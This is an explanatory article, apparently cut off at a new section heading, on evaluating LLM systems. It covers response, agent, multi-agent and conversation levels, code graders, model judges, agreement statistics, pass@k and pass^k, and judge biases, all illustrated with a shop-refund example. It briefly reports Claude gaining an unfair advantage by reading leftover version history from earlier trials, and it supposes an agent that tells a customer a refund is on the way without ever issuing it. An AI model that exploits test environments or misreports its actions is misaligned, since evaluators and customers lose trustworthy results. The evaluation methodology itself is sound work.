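# Evaluating LLM systems at four levels: single responses, single agents, groups of agents and whole conversations

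## What is graded, and what does the grading

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a text. To evaluate a system built on one, a developer runs it on chosen inputs and uses some procedure to turn the result into a verdict or a score. For early models, this meant one prompt, one reply and one rule for marking the reply. Developers now also build agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. An agent can write a good reply while doing the wrong thing. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions. The survey separates what to evaluate from how to evaluate it. Developers can combine these choices fairly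 freely, since a program, a second language model or a person can each grade anything from one sentence to a week of work.

Anthropic's 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the parts of an agent evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt is a trial, or run. The transcript is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. A grader scores some aspect of the agent's performance, and one task can have several graders. The distinction between transcript and outcome matters most in practice. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

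### The four levels

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant to refund headphones bought for 90 dollars twelve days ago. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to 100 dollars within 30 days, so the right result is one refund of exactly 90 dollars. Agents do get routine cases like this wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for four kinds of rule violation in simulated airline customer service, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind across the models they tested.

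At the single-response level, the grader receives an input and one reply. If it also has the policy text, it can catch a reply that wrongly gives the refund window as 14 days.

Now suppose the reply seems accurate and polite, and it tells the customer that 90 dollars are on the way, but the agent never called the refund tool. The reply doesn't show this, so the grader needs the transcript and the outcome of the agent's run, which make up the second level.

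The third level covers several agents that exchange messages or share an environment. Suppose the shop divides the work between a returns agent and a billing agent. The returns agent issues the refund and passes the case on with a note that the customer is owed 90 dollars. The billing agent reads the note and issues the refund again. Each agent's transcript shows an eligible request and a correct amount. To find the mistake, a grader needs the messages between the agents and the total refunded, which is 180 dollars.

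At the fourth level, the grader receives every turn between the user and the system. The agents might coordinate properly and the customer might get 90 dollars once, so that the database and the messages between the agents are correct, even though the assistant's second message wrongly said the return window had closed. If the assistant gave way only after the customer quoted the policy, a less persistent customer would have left without the money.

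These levels overlap, because a support agent acts and converses at the same time. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, each run is also a conversation. One language model plays the customer while the agent under test answers and calls tools. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed. Yao and colleagues point out that a run can pass both checks and still break the rules, for example when the agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The benchmark can miss such a fault in the conversation because it scores the run mostly by its outcome.

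Some evidence suggests that the levels also require different abilities. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 161 tasks of operating software services and 38 consultations in which a simulated user gradually reveals the problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for second place in the consultations and came seventh in the service tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets differ in subject matter as well as in form, but a shop that tested its assistant on only one kind of task would have little basis for predicting how it would do on the other. Grading everything at the widest level does not solve the problem either. Arize's *evaluation levels*, a documentation page from a vendor of evaluation software, treats the level as the first design decision, since a grader with too little data cannot judge and one with too much loses focus.

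### The four kinds of grading

A code check is a program that applies fixed rules, such as looking for a string in the reply, running a unit test or comparing two databases. It costs almost nothing to run, returns the same verdict every time, and when it fails a run, an engineer can find out why. But it is rigid, so a check that searches for "90.00" will fail a reply that contains "90 dollars". Such faults can have a large effect on scores. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Anthropic found that the grading had, among other faults, rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after the test was repaired and the agent was given a less restrictive set-up.

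A model judge is a language model prompted to grade, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). It can assess things that no fixed rule captures, such as whether the assistant explained the refund clearly. It is also cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judge models, ranging from 0.15 to 5 dollars per million input tokens (words or pieces of words). At those prices, reading a 10,000-token transcript costs between 0.15 and 5 cents. But a judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, and some judges favour whichever of two answers comes first, so a developer has to calibrate the judge against human grades before relying on it.

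Hybrid evaluation combines two or more kinds of grader in one verdict. Anthropic sketches such a test for a support agent with a frustrated customer and a refund limit of 100 dollars. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity and stayed within the limit, and that the exchange took no more than ten turns. A model judge rates empathy and the clarity of the explanation. The developer must then decide whether every grader has to pass or a weighted total has to reach a threshold. With a weighted total, a high empathy score could make up for a missing refund. The case for mixing graders rests partly on a test by Ye and colleagues, who gave a model judge the full transcript of each run and the source code of their graders. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their combined pipeline had found with code checks.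 The count excludes violations that both methods missed, so it doesn't show how many the pipeline missed.

Human grading remains the standard for subjective qualities and safety-critical judgments, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. It is slow and expensive, it often needs specialists, and two competent people may disagree about the same conversation. Developers therefore tend to have people set the criteria, label a sample of a few hundred cases, and audit the automated graders that handle the rest.

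### Testing the grader

To find out how far to trust a grader, a developer has people label a sample of replies or runs, applies the grader to the same sample and compares its grades with the labels. Two rates describe the result. For a judge that recognises correct answers, the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it marks correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers it marks correct. For a judge that flags violations, "positive" means a violation.

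*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about legislation, gives a full comparison between a model judge and human raters on GPT-4o's answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72.0% of the answers and rejected 28.0%. The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted (its true-positive rate) and about 3% of those they rejected (its false-positive rate). These make up 61.2% and 0.9% of all answers, so the judge would give a score of 62.1% to a system that people score at 72.0%. Its score is lower because it is strict and tended to reject answers that were factually consistent but lacked detail.

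The general relation appears in Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Here TPR and FPR stand for the true-positive and false-positive rates. It follows that any difference between two systems shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR. For the legal judge this factor is about 0.82, so a real improvement of ten points would show up as roughly eight, provided that the judge errs equally often on both systems. (A developer can also run the equation backwards to correct a score, using rates estimated on human-labelled cases, the starting point of *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).)

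Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is a poor substitute for the two rates when one label is rare. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 cases, of which 83 are violations. The first judge finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the second finds 47 and raises 69. The second is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, although it misses 36 violations and the first misses 20. A grader that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable cases left alone. On that measure the first judge scores 0.81 and the second 0.75. Balanced accuracy suits their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. But a shop that sends every flagged conversation to a member of staff might reasonably choose the second judge,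 because it raises about half as many false alarms.

Sometimes neither rater counts as the truth, as when two people label the same conversations. The usual statistic is then Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for what chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same mix of grades at random. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of the items and agree on 90% of them. If each passed items at random at that rate, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is low because the raters often disagree about which items fail. Out of 100 items, both raters pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, so each rater fails 10 items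 and the other agrees on only half of them.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' left eyes, or 88%. Nearly all the verdicts were favourable, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that both verdicts were about equally common, still with 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges for this reason, and because correcting for chance has no purpose once the true labels are known. Norman and colleagues nevertheless make it their main measure, because raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, their best judges agreed with people about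 85% of the time but had a kappa near 0.5. Part of that gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Kappa is easiest to interpret beside the full table of counts.

Any errors in the reference labels carry over into all of these statistics. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found faults in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

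### One attempt or several

An agent that refunds the headphones correctly today may fail on the same request tomorrow, because language models and their tools behave somewhat differently from run to run. Two measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%.

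Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can try several candidates and keep one that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave an unbiased estimator for it. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer service, where consistency matters more. In their tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the c successes. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, then pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The benchmark score is the average over tasks. For example, seven successes in ten runs give a pass^3 of 35/120, or about 29%.

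Pass^k and pass@k have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. The shortcut of raising the overall success rate to the power k works only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but tasks differ in difficulty. If half of the shop's test tasks succeed every time and the other half succeed half the time, the average is still 75%, but pass^3 is 56% and pass@3 is 94%. The shortcut's error is much larger in real data. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. The shortcut would predict a pass^5 of 0.5% and a pass@5 of 88%, but the measured values were 15.5% and 52.9% because the agent solved some tasks dependably and others hardly ever.

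Shared conditions between runs have a similar effect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts depend on a common hidden factor, pass^k is at least the shortcut's value, and recommends inspecting the set-up when the gap is large. The factor may be a fault in the test. Anthropic reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading version history left over from earlier trials, so each run should start from a clean environment.

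For a shop, the average success rate gives the share of customers who get the right result, and pass^k shows whether failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request or occur at random. Random failures are harder for an engineer to fix than concentrated ones, and they also make any single measurement less reliable. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each configuration, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, enough to obscure many published improvements. Scores from a small test suite are also coarse, since with 50 refund tasks run once each, a single task changing from fail to pass raises the score by two percentage points.

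## Grading a single response with code and with a model judge

Suppose the shop's assistant tells the customer, "We will refund 90 dollars, because you bought the headphones within our 30-day return window." A program can check the amount but mostly can't check the explanation. Developers usually start with whatever a program can check and leave the rest to a model judge or a person.

### What a rule can settle

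Exact matching compares the reply, or a piece of it, with a stored string. It works when the right answer can be written only one way, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle personal information about third parties, found exact matching too strict for some questions and used two model judges to regrade the answers. Regular expressions, which describe patterns, allow more variation, but they can only find what the reply states. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) abandoned them for one task because many replies implied an answer without stating it clearly.

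Fuzzy matching accepts any string close enough to the stored answer, often measured by how many characters differ. Similar spelling is a poor guide to similar meaning. If the stored answer is "90 dollars", a 90% threshold accepts "80 dollars", which differs in one character out of ten, but rejects "ninety dollars", which scores about 57%. For amounts, it is safer to extract the number and compare it numerically, within a tolerance that suits the task. A refund should match to the cent, but a scientific result may reasonably differ in the last decimals.

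A badly chosen tolerance was one of the faults behind Claude Opus 4.5's low first score on CORE-Bench. The benchmark's developers described the problem in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They had run each task by hand three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval calculated from the three results. Some computations are deterministic, so their three results were identical and the interval shrank to a single point. The grader then counted tiny numerical differences as errors, which would explain why it rejected 96.12 when the expected value was 96.124991…. A rule that rounds the expected value to as many decimal places as the answer gives would have accepted 96.12.

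The post also gives two causes for the rise from 42% to 95%. Replacing the developers' standard agent software with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78% before any change to the grading. The developers then read the agent's answers, marked eight tasks correct that the program had failed, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, so they account for about a third of the rise. The grading errors had gone unnoticed because they had little effect while agents were weak. When the developers built the benchmark, the best agent scored about 20%, so there were few correct answers for the program to wrongly reject.

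If another program will use the reply, the developer can require a fixed structure, such as a JSON object (a text format with named fields) containing an amount, a currency and a message. A schema validator confirms that every field is present and has the right type. It would still pass a wrong amount, such as 900, so the developer also has to check the value. Code can also check many instructions about form, such as a limit of 80 words or a requirement to include the order number. Models often break such instructions. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models to summarise news articles in a tenth of the original length. Using a word counter, they found that the best model's first drafts came within 10% of the target length 60% of the time, and the worst model's did so 7% of the time.

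Programs grade code especially well because they can run it. Suppose the shop asks a model to write a function that decides whether a refund is allowed. A test calls the function with 12 days and 90 dollars and checks that it returns yes, then calls it with 31 days and 90 dollars and checks that it returns no. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, also uses tests. According to Anthropic, a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. But tests check only the cases they contain, so a function that wrongly refuses refunds after 29 days will pass if no test tries exactly 30.

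The explanation in the refund reply is harder to check with code. Another reply might read, "Our 30-day return window does not cover headphones, but we will refund 90 dollars as a courtesy." Both replies contain the right amount and the phrase "30-day return window", and both would pass any sensible length limit, but the second misstates the policy. A developer could add a rule against the words "does not cover", but a model can word the same mistake in many other ways, and the rule would also reject correct statements about items the policy excludes. The grader has to use the meaning of the replies to tell them apart.

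### What goes into a judge's prompt

For a model judge, a program assembles a prompt from the user's message, the reply, a criterion and a description of the verdict that the judge should return. The short prompt in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, gives the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and allows only the word yes or no as output. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) prints a longer prompt, in which the judge must write out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10 on a single criterion. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so the reasoning can affect the score only if it comes first.

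A program then has to extract the verdict, and this step can fail too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers, and about 24% of its verdicts did not parse. Ayyagari solved the problem by enforcing a schema that allowed only "A", "B" or "tie". Anthropic also recommends letting the judge return a verdict such as "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it does not make up a judgment.

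A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, a judge with the expected answer in its prompt agreed with people on 99 of 100 replies. Judging without a reference is less dependable. *PQR* (2026) had three models grade a shopping assistant's answers against written criteria and found 77% accuracy when it compared the grades with the consensus of three e-commerce experts. The two tasks differ too much for the gap to show how much a reference helps, but the shop's questions are closer to the shopping assistant's, and many of them have no reference answer. The shop can at least put the text of its refund policy in the judge's prompt.

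The developer also has to choose between scoring one reply and comparing two. Comparison became popular through MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. They reported that GPT-4's judgments agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. People agreed with each other about as often, at 81% with ties left out and 63% with ties included, according to figures that *MindTailor* (2026) cites. That result gave model judges credibility. MT-Bench has since become too easy for its scores to separate good models, and the average score in Ayyagari's tests was 9.58 out of 10.

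Comparison can separate replies that would all score 9 or 10, but it can also produce a winner where there is no real difference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, took 29 questions with two good answers each and had two small OpenAI models judge the answers 50 times, both in pairs and singly. The two answers' average single scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale. In the paired comparisons the judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. Comparison suits a shop choosing between two versions of its assistant, if the judge may call a tie. To monitor the replies customers receive, the shop needs scores for single replies, since there is nothing to compare them with.

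### Yes/no questions and how to add them up

A single score for overall quality requires the judge to weigh accuracy, tone and completeness together, and a developer who gets back a 7 can't tell what to fix. Many evaluators therefore split the rubric into yes/no questions. Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) automated the splitting in *Ask, Don't Judge*. Their method, BinEval, has a model turn the task's instructions into a list of explicit requirements and then turn each requirement into yes/no questions. It groups the questions by dimension, such as coherence or factual consistency. A judge answers each question independently, and the score for a dimension is the share of its questions answered yes.

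Cho and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of news summaries in a data set called SummEval. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a set of notes on the paper, gives BinEval an average rank correlation of 0.563, the best of the methods tested (1 would mean identical rankings). BinEval led on coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval, an older method that gives one score per dimension, did better on relevance. That makes sense, because whether a summary picked the right things to mention depends on the whole article and is hard to split into separate checks. Part of BinEval's overall lead may come from the judge model, since its best results used Claude and G-Eval's best results used GPT-4. But BinEval also beat G-Eval when it ran on a weaker open-weight model.

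For the refund reply, the questions might be whether it gives the amount as 90 dollars, describes the 30-day window correctly, tells the customer when the money will arrive, and is polite. The developer then has to combine the answers. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial search agents, reports three totals side by side. The plain pass rate counts all criteria equally. The weighted score is

S = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

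where zᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight that an expert gave the criterion. The strict pass requires every criterion. If the shop weights its four criteria at 40, 30, 20 and 10, a reply that fails only on the return window gets a plain pass rate of 75%, a weighted score of 70% and no strict pass.

The strict pass suits cases where any single mistake could hurt the customer, but it also compounds the judge's errors. FinFIRST has about six criteria per question. If a judge rules correctly on each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will approve only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of flawless answers. A single judging error has less effect on the weighted score. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests replies to people in crisis, uses clinicians' weights from 1 to 20 and takes the majority verdict of three judges on each criterion. It also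 gives empty replies a score of zero. Without such a rule, empty replies can pass. τ-bench once counted them as successes, according to the CORE-Bench developers.

Anthropic recommends a separate judge call for each dimension, which multiplies the cost and may not always be necessary. *BADGER* (2026), a study of business data assistants, scored 50 test cases on six dimensions, first with all six in one call and then with a separate call for each. The scores differed by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single call took about 65% less time.

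A judge's answer to a yes/no question can depend on how the developer words it. A consistent judge that says yes to "Is this reply toxic?" should say no to "Is this reply non-toxic?". *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) uses such pairs to test judges, and Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports that models are often inconsistent in this way on moral questions. A shop could run a similar check by asking the judge both whether a reply describes the policy correctly and whether it misdescribes it. If the two answers conflict, a person should read the reply.

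### Position bias

When a judge compares two replies, their order can determine its verdict. An evaluator can measure this by showing the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the same slot both times, its verdict has flipped from one reply to the other. The flip rate is f + s, where f is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times and s is the share on which it picks the second slot both times. Norman and colleagues use the term position bias for a different measure, the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. If the judge must name a winner each time, this equals |f − s| / 2.

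Flip rate and position bias can give very different impressions of the same judge. In one of Zarei and colleagues' settings, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 12.3%. Its flip rate was about 24%, but its position bias was 0.005. In another setting, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot both times on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%, which gives a flip rate of 53% and a position bias of 0.256. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found position biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. A judge with a bias near zero doesn't consistently favour one slot, but it may still flip often.

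Position bias also depends on the task and the layout of the prompt, so a developer can't just look up a judge's bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' tests. But on summaries from SummEval, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 795 pairs for which the same model chose the same slot in both orders, and it chose the second slot in 794 of them. When Zarei and colleagues moved the source article from before the summaries to after them, three of their four judges switched from favouring the first summary to favouring the second. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

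A verdict that flips when the two replies swap places carries almost no information about which reply is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively right. Depending on the judge, verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were right 60% to 69% of the time, while those that flipped were right 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The usual remedy is therefore to run both orders and count a win only when both verdicts name the same reply. This doubles the number of judge calls and leaves some pairs without a winner.

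Zarei and colleagues tried to make the judges themselves more stable by allowing the verdict "Equal" and having the judge write an analysis of each summary on four criteria before comparing the summaries. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without them. When judges gave one overall verdict, offering "Equal" without the analysis raised disagreement in six of eight settings. Even with both changes, the judges named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of the comparisons and called most of the rest equal. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could not tell whether the more consistent judges were also more accurate.

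### Length

Since the first model judges, evaluators have worried that judges favor longer replies because of their length. The recent evidence conflicts. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and the researchers suggest that length bias is no longer much of a problem. Zarei and colleagues computed a similar correlation for news summaries and got about 0.25. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so differences between old and new judges can't fully explain the conflict.

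The task probably matters more. A longer summary can hold more of the article's facts, so a judge may prefer it for its content. Zarei and colleagues then forced all summaries to about the same length, using a program that counted the words and sent each summary back to the model, with its distance from the target, until it fitted. The summaries then differed by about one word on average, and the longer one won 57% of the time. Matching the lengths removed most of the advantage but doesn't show how much of it was unfair, because cutting a summary also cuts its content.

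Rewriting replies is of little use to a shop that wants to grade them as customers received them. The shop could instead check length with a separate rule and tell the judge to ignore length, then test on its own replies whether longer ones still score higher. Leaderboards can also correct the overall result statistically. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, which ranks models by comparing them with a fixed model, adjusts each model's win rate for length. As Ayyagari points out, this adjustment doesn't change individual verdicts, so it can't help decide whether a particular reply was good.

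### A judge's own answers

A judge that gives its own answers high grades may be biased, or the answers may deserve those grades. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates these explanations by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank a panel of other judges gave the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the panel did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges also favoured answers from other models in the same family about as much as their own.

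Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and it might pick another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as self-preference only how much more likely a judge is to pick its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from a model of about equal ability.

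Another possible cause is familiarity, since a model's own text is more predictable to it than other text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing only the outputs that each judge found most predictable. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health conversations. Familiarity might therefore explain most of the bias in health conversations, but not in programming. Self-preference is not universal, since Zarei and colleagues found none overall when GPT-OSS-120b judged its own summaries. A shop can avoid much of the risk by using a judge from a different family than the model behind its assistant.

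### Verdicts that change between runs

Developers often set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero and expect repeatable verdicts. Ayyagari tested this by running four judges on Google's cloud platform ten times each on the same items. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts. The highest rate for any judge was 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but on the items where its verdict varied at all, the rate was about 40%. The instability is concentrated in close calls, which are often the cases an evaluator most wants to settle.

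Much of this noise averages out over a large test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models, the same models came out on top in all ten runs. Two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority reduces the noise in individual verdicts. Yagubyan estimated that 11 votes were needed, on average, to reproduce the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability. That estimate comes from close pairs and small older judges at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between votes, so part of the variation was position bias. A current judge at temperature zero should need fewer votes on most replies.

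Repeating a judgment can't remove a bias that affects every run in the same way. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' study, with a reliability of 0.992 between runs, but it also had the largest position bias. Adding a different judge reveals more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari used 15 pairs of models, each with a reason to expect one model to be better. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 12 of the pairs in the expected order in every run, but only 8 pairs got the expected order from every judge that evaluated them.

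Even a panel has limits, because language models learn from similar data and may share their mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats the scores of judges and people as directions in a mathematical space. If the judges all point in a similar direction that differs from the human one, averaging more of them reduces random variation but doesn't remove their shared error. The researchers found a gap between the judges and people at every stage of training they tried. High agreement among three judges is therefore weak evidence that the shop's customers would agree with them.

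### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Bandyopadhyay (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* that most uses of a model judge assume that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. This is true of some tasks. For example, a judge can recognize that a reply is rude without being able to write a better one. But it needs either the relevant knowledge or a source in its prompt to recognize that a calculation is wrong or that a reply misquotes a policy.

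Benchmarks for judges vary widely in how much knowledge they require. The table lists seven, with the sizes that Norman and colleagues and *RubriX* (2026) used.

| Benchmark | What the judge decides | Standard of comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which chatbot answer is better | Expert human preferences | 2,391 comparisons |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | Objective correctness | 350 items |
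| RewardBench | Which reply is the better one | Chosen and rejected replies | 2,981 pairs |
| HealthBench | Whether a health reply meets a criterion | 2–5 physicians | 29,511 judgments |
| JudgmentBench (checklist part) | Whether a legal answer meets a criterion | Practising lawyers | 17,365 judgments |
| SummEval | How good a summary is on four dimensions | Three experts | 6,400 judgments |
| QAGS | Whether the article supports a summary | Three crowd workers | 474 summaries |

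A judge that does well on preferences may do badly on correctness. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-4o agreed with the correct label on 67% of JudgeBench items, not far above the half that guessing would give, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96%. On MT-Bench the same two models were almost level, at 83% and 85%. A shop that chose its judge by MT-Bench would see almost no difference between them, although one is far better at recognising a wrong answer. (Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that some newer models do before answering, so those models might score higher in normal use.)

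Stronger judges still lack knowledge that is private, new or obscure. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (July 2026) describes one language model writing code for a technology it knows poorly and another model grading that code. The judge probably has the same gaps as the writer. Given a vague criterion such as "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a software kit for programmers), it relies on its partial understanding and gives incomplete code high scores. The article gives no error rates, but the mechanism would also apply to the shop. If the judge's prompt doesn't include the refund policy, a reply that gives a 14-day window will look plausible to the judge, because many shops have one.

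Microsoft's remedy is to write the missing knowledge into the criteria. Each check states what passes, what fails and when to skip it. For example, a check on how a program stores its access keys passes if the program loads them from a protected place, fails if they appear in the source code, and is skipped if the program uses no keys. Without the option to skip, the judge has to grade code that doesn't exist, and its grades become inconsistent. Someone who knows the technology has to write or at least correct these criteria, because a model that lacks the same knowledge would write plausible checks for the wrong thing. Microsoft adds that the developer has to build and run the code, because code can look right and still fail.

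Its engineers also moved some of the judge's work back into ordinary programs. The judge could find which version of a software package a project used but could not reliably tell whether it was the latest, so they had a program compare the versions and return true or false to the judge. The judge had also calculated total scores, which looked plausible but were wrong. Now it gives a verdict and its evidence for each check, and a program adds up the results. The shop could similarly have code calculate whether twelve days falls within the return window and have the judge decide whether the reply explains this correctly.

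### The same question several times

One reply to one question is little evidence of a model's reliability, even if the grading is perfect. To measure how much a single try can miss, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a reference answer or a rubric, with written rules for when two forms of a number or a choice count as the same.

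The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. This probability averaged 85.8% for the same five models and was highest for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the probability of 16 correct answers.

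The consistency score falls quickly because it multiplies the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family. Suppose a model answers each question six times and gets 23 of the 24 answers right. Three questions have a pass^4 of 1. The fourth has five correct answers out of six, so its pass^4 is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or 5/15, and the whole family scores 0.33. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher than the roughly 70% that independent errors would give, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

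Errors by the judge could produce some of this gap, since a family fails if the judge wrongly rejects even one answer. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that the judge had rejected, and it flagged 3% of them as possibly correct. If that share holds for the best models, these errors would lower their consistency by at most about two points, far less than the gap. The review didn't cover accepted answers, so it gives no estimate of how many of those were wrong.

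The figures don't measure error rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for a refund request in text. People made mistakes too, with individual raters getting 90.8% of the original questions right. A shop could easily use the same method by writing four versions of the headphones request, with different wording, dates and prices, and running each one six times. If the assistant gets the policy right in 23 replies and wrong in one, the developer can start by examining the version that failed. A test with one reply per version would most likely have missed the error.

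## Grading one agent by the result it leaves

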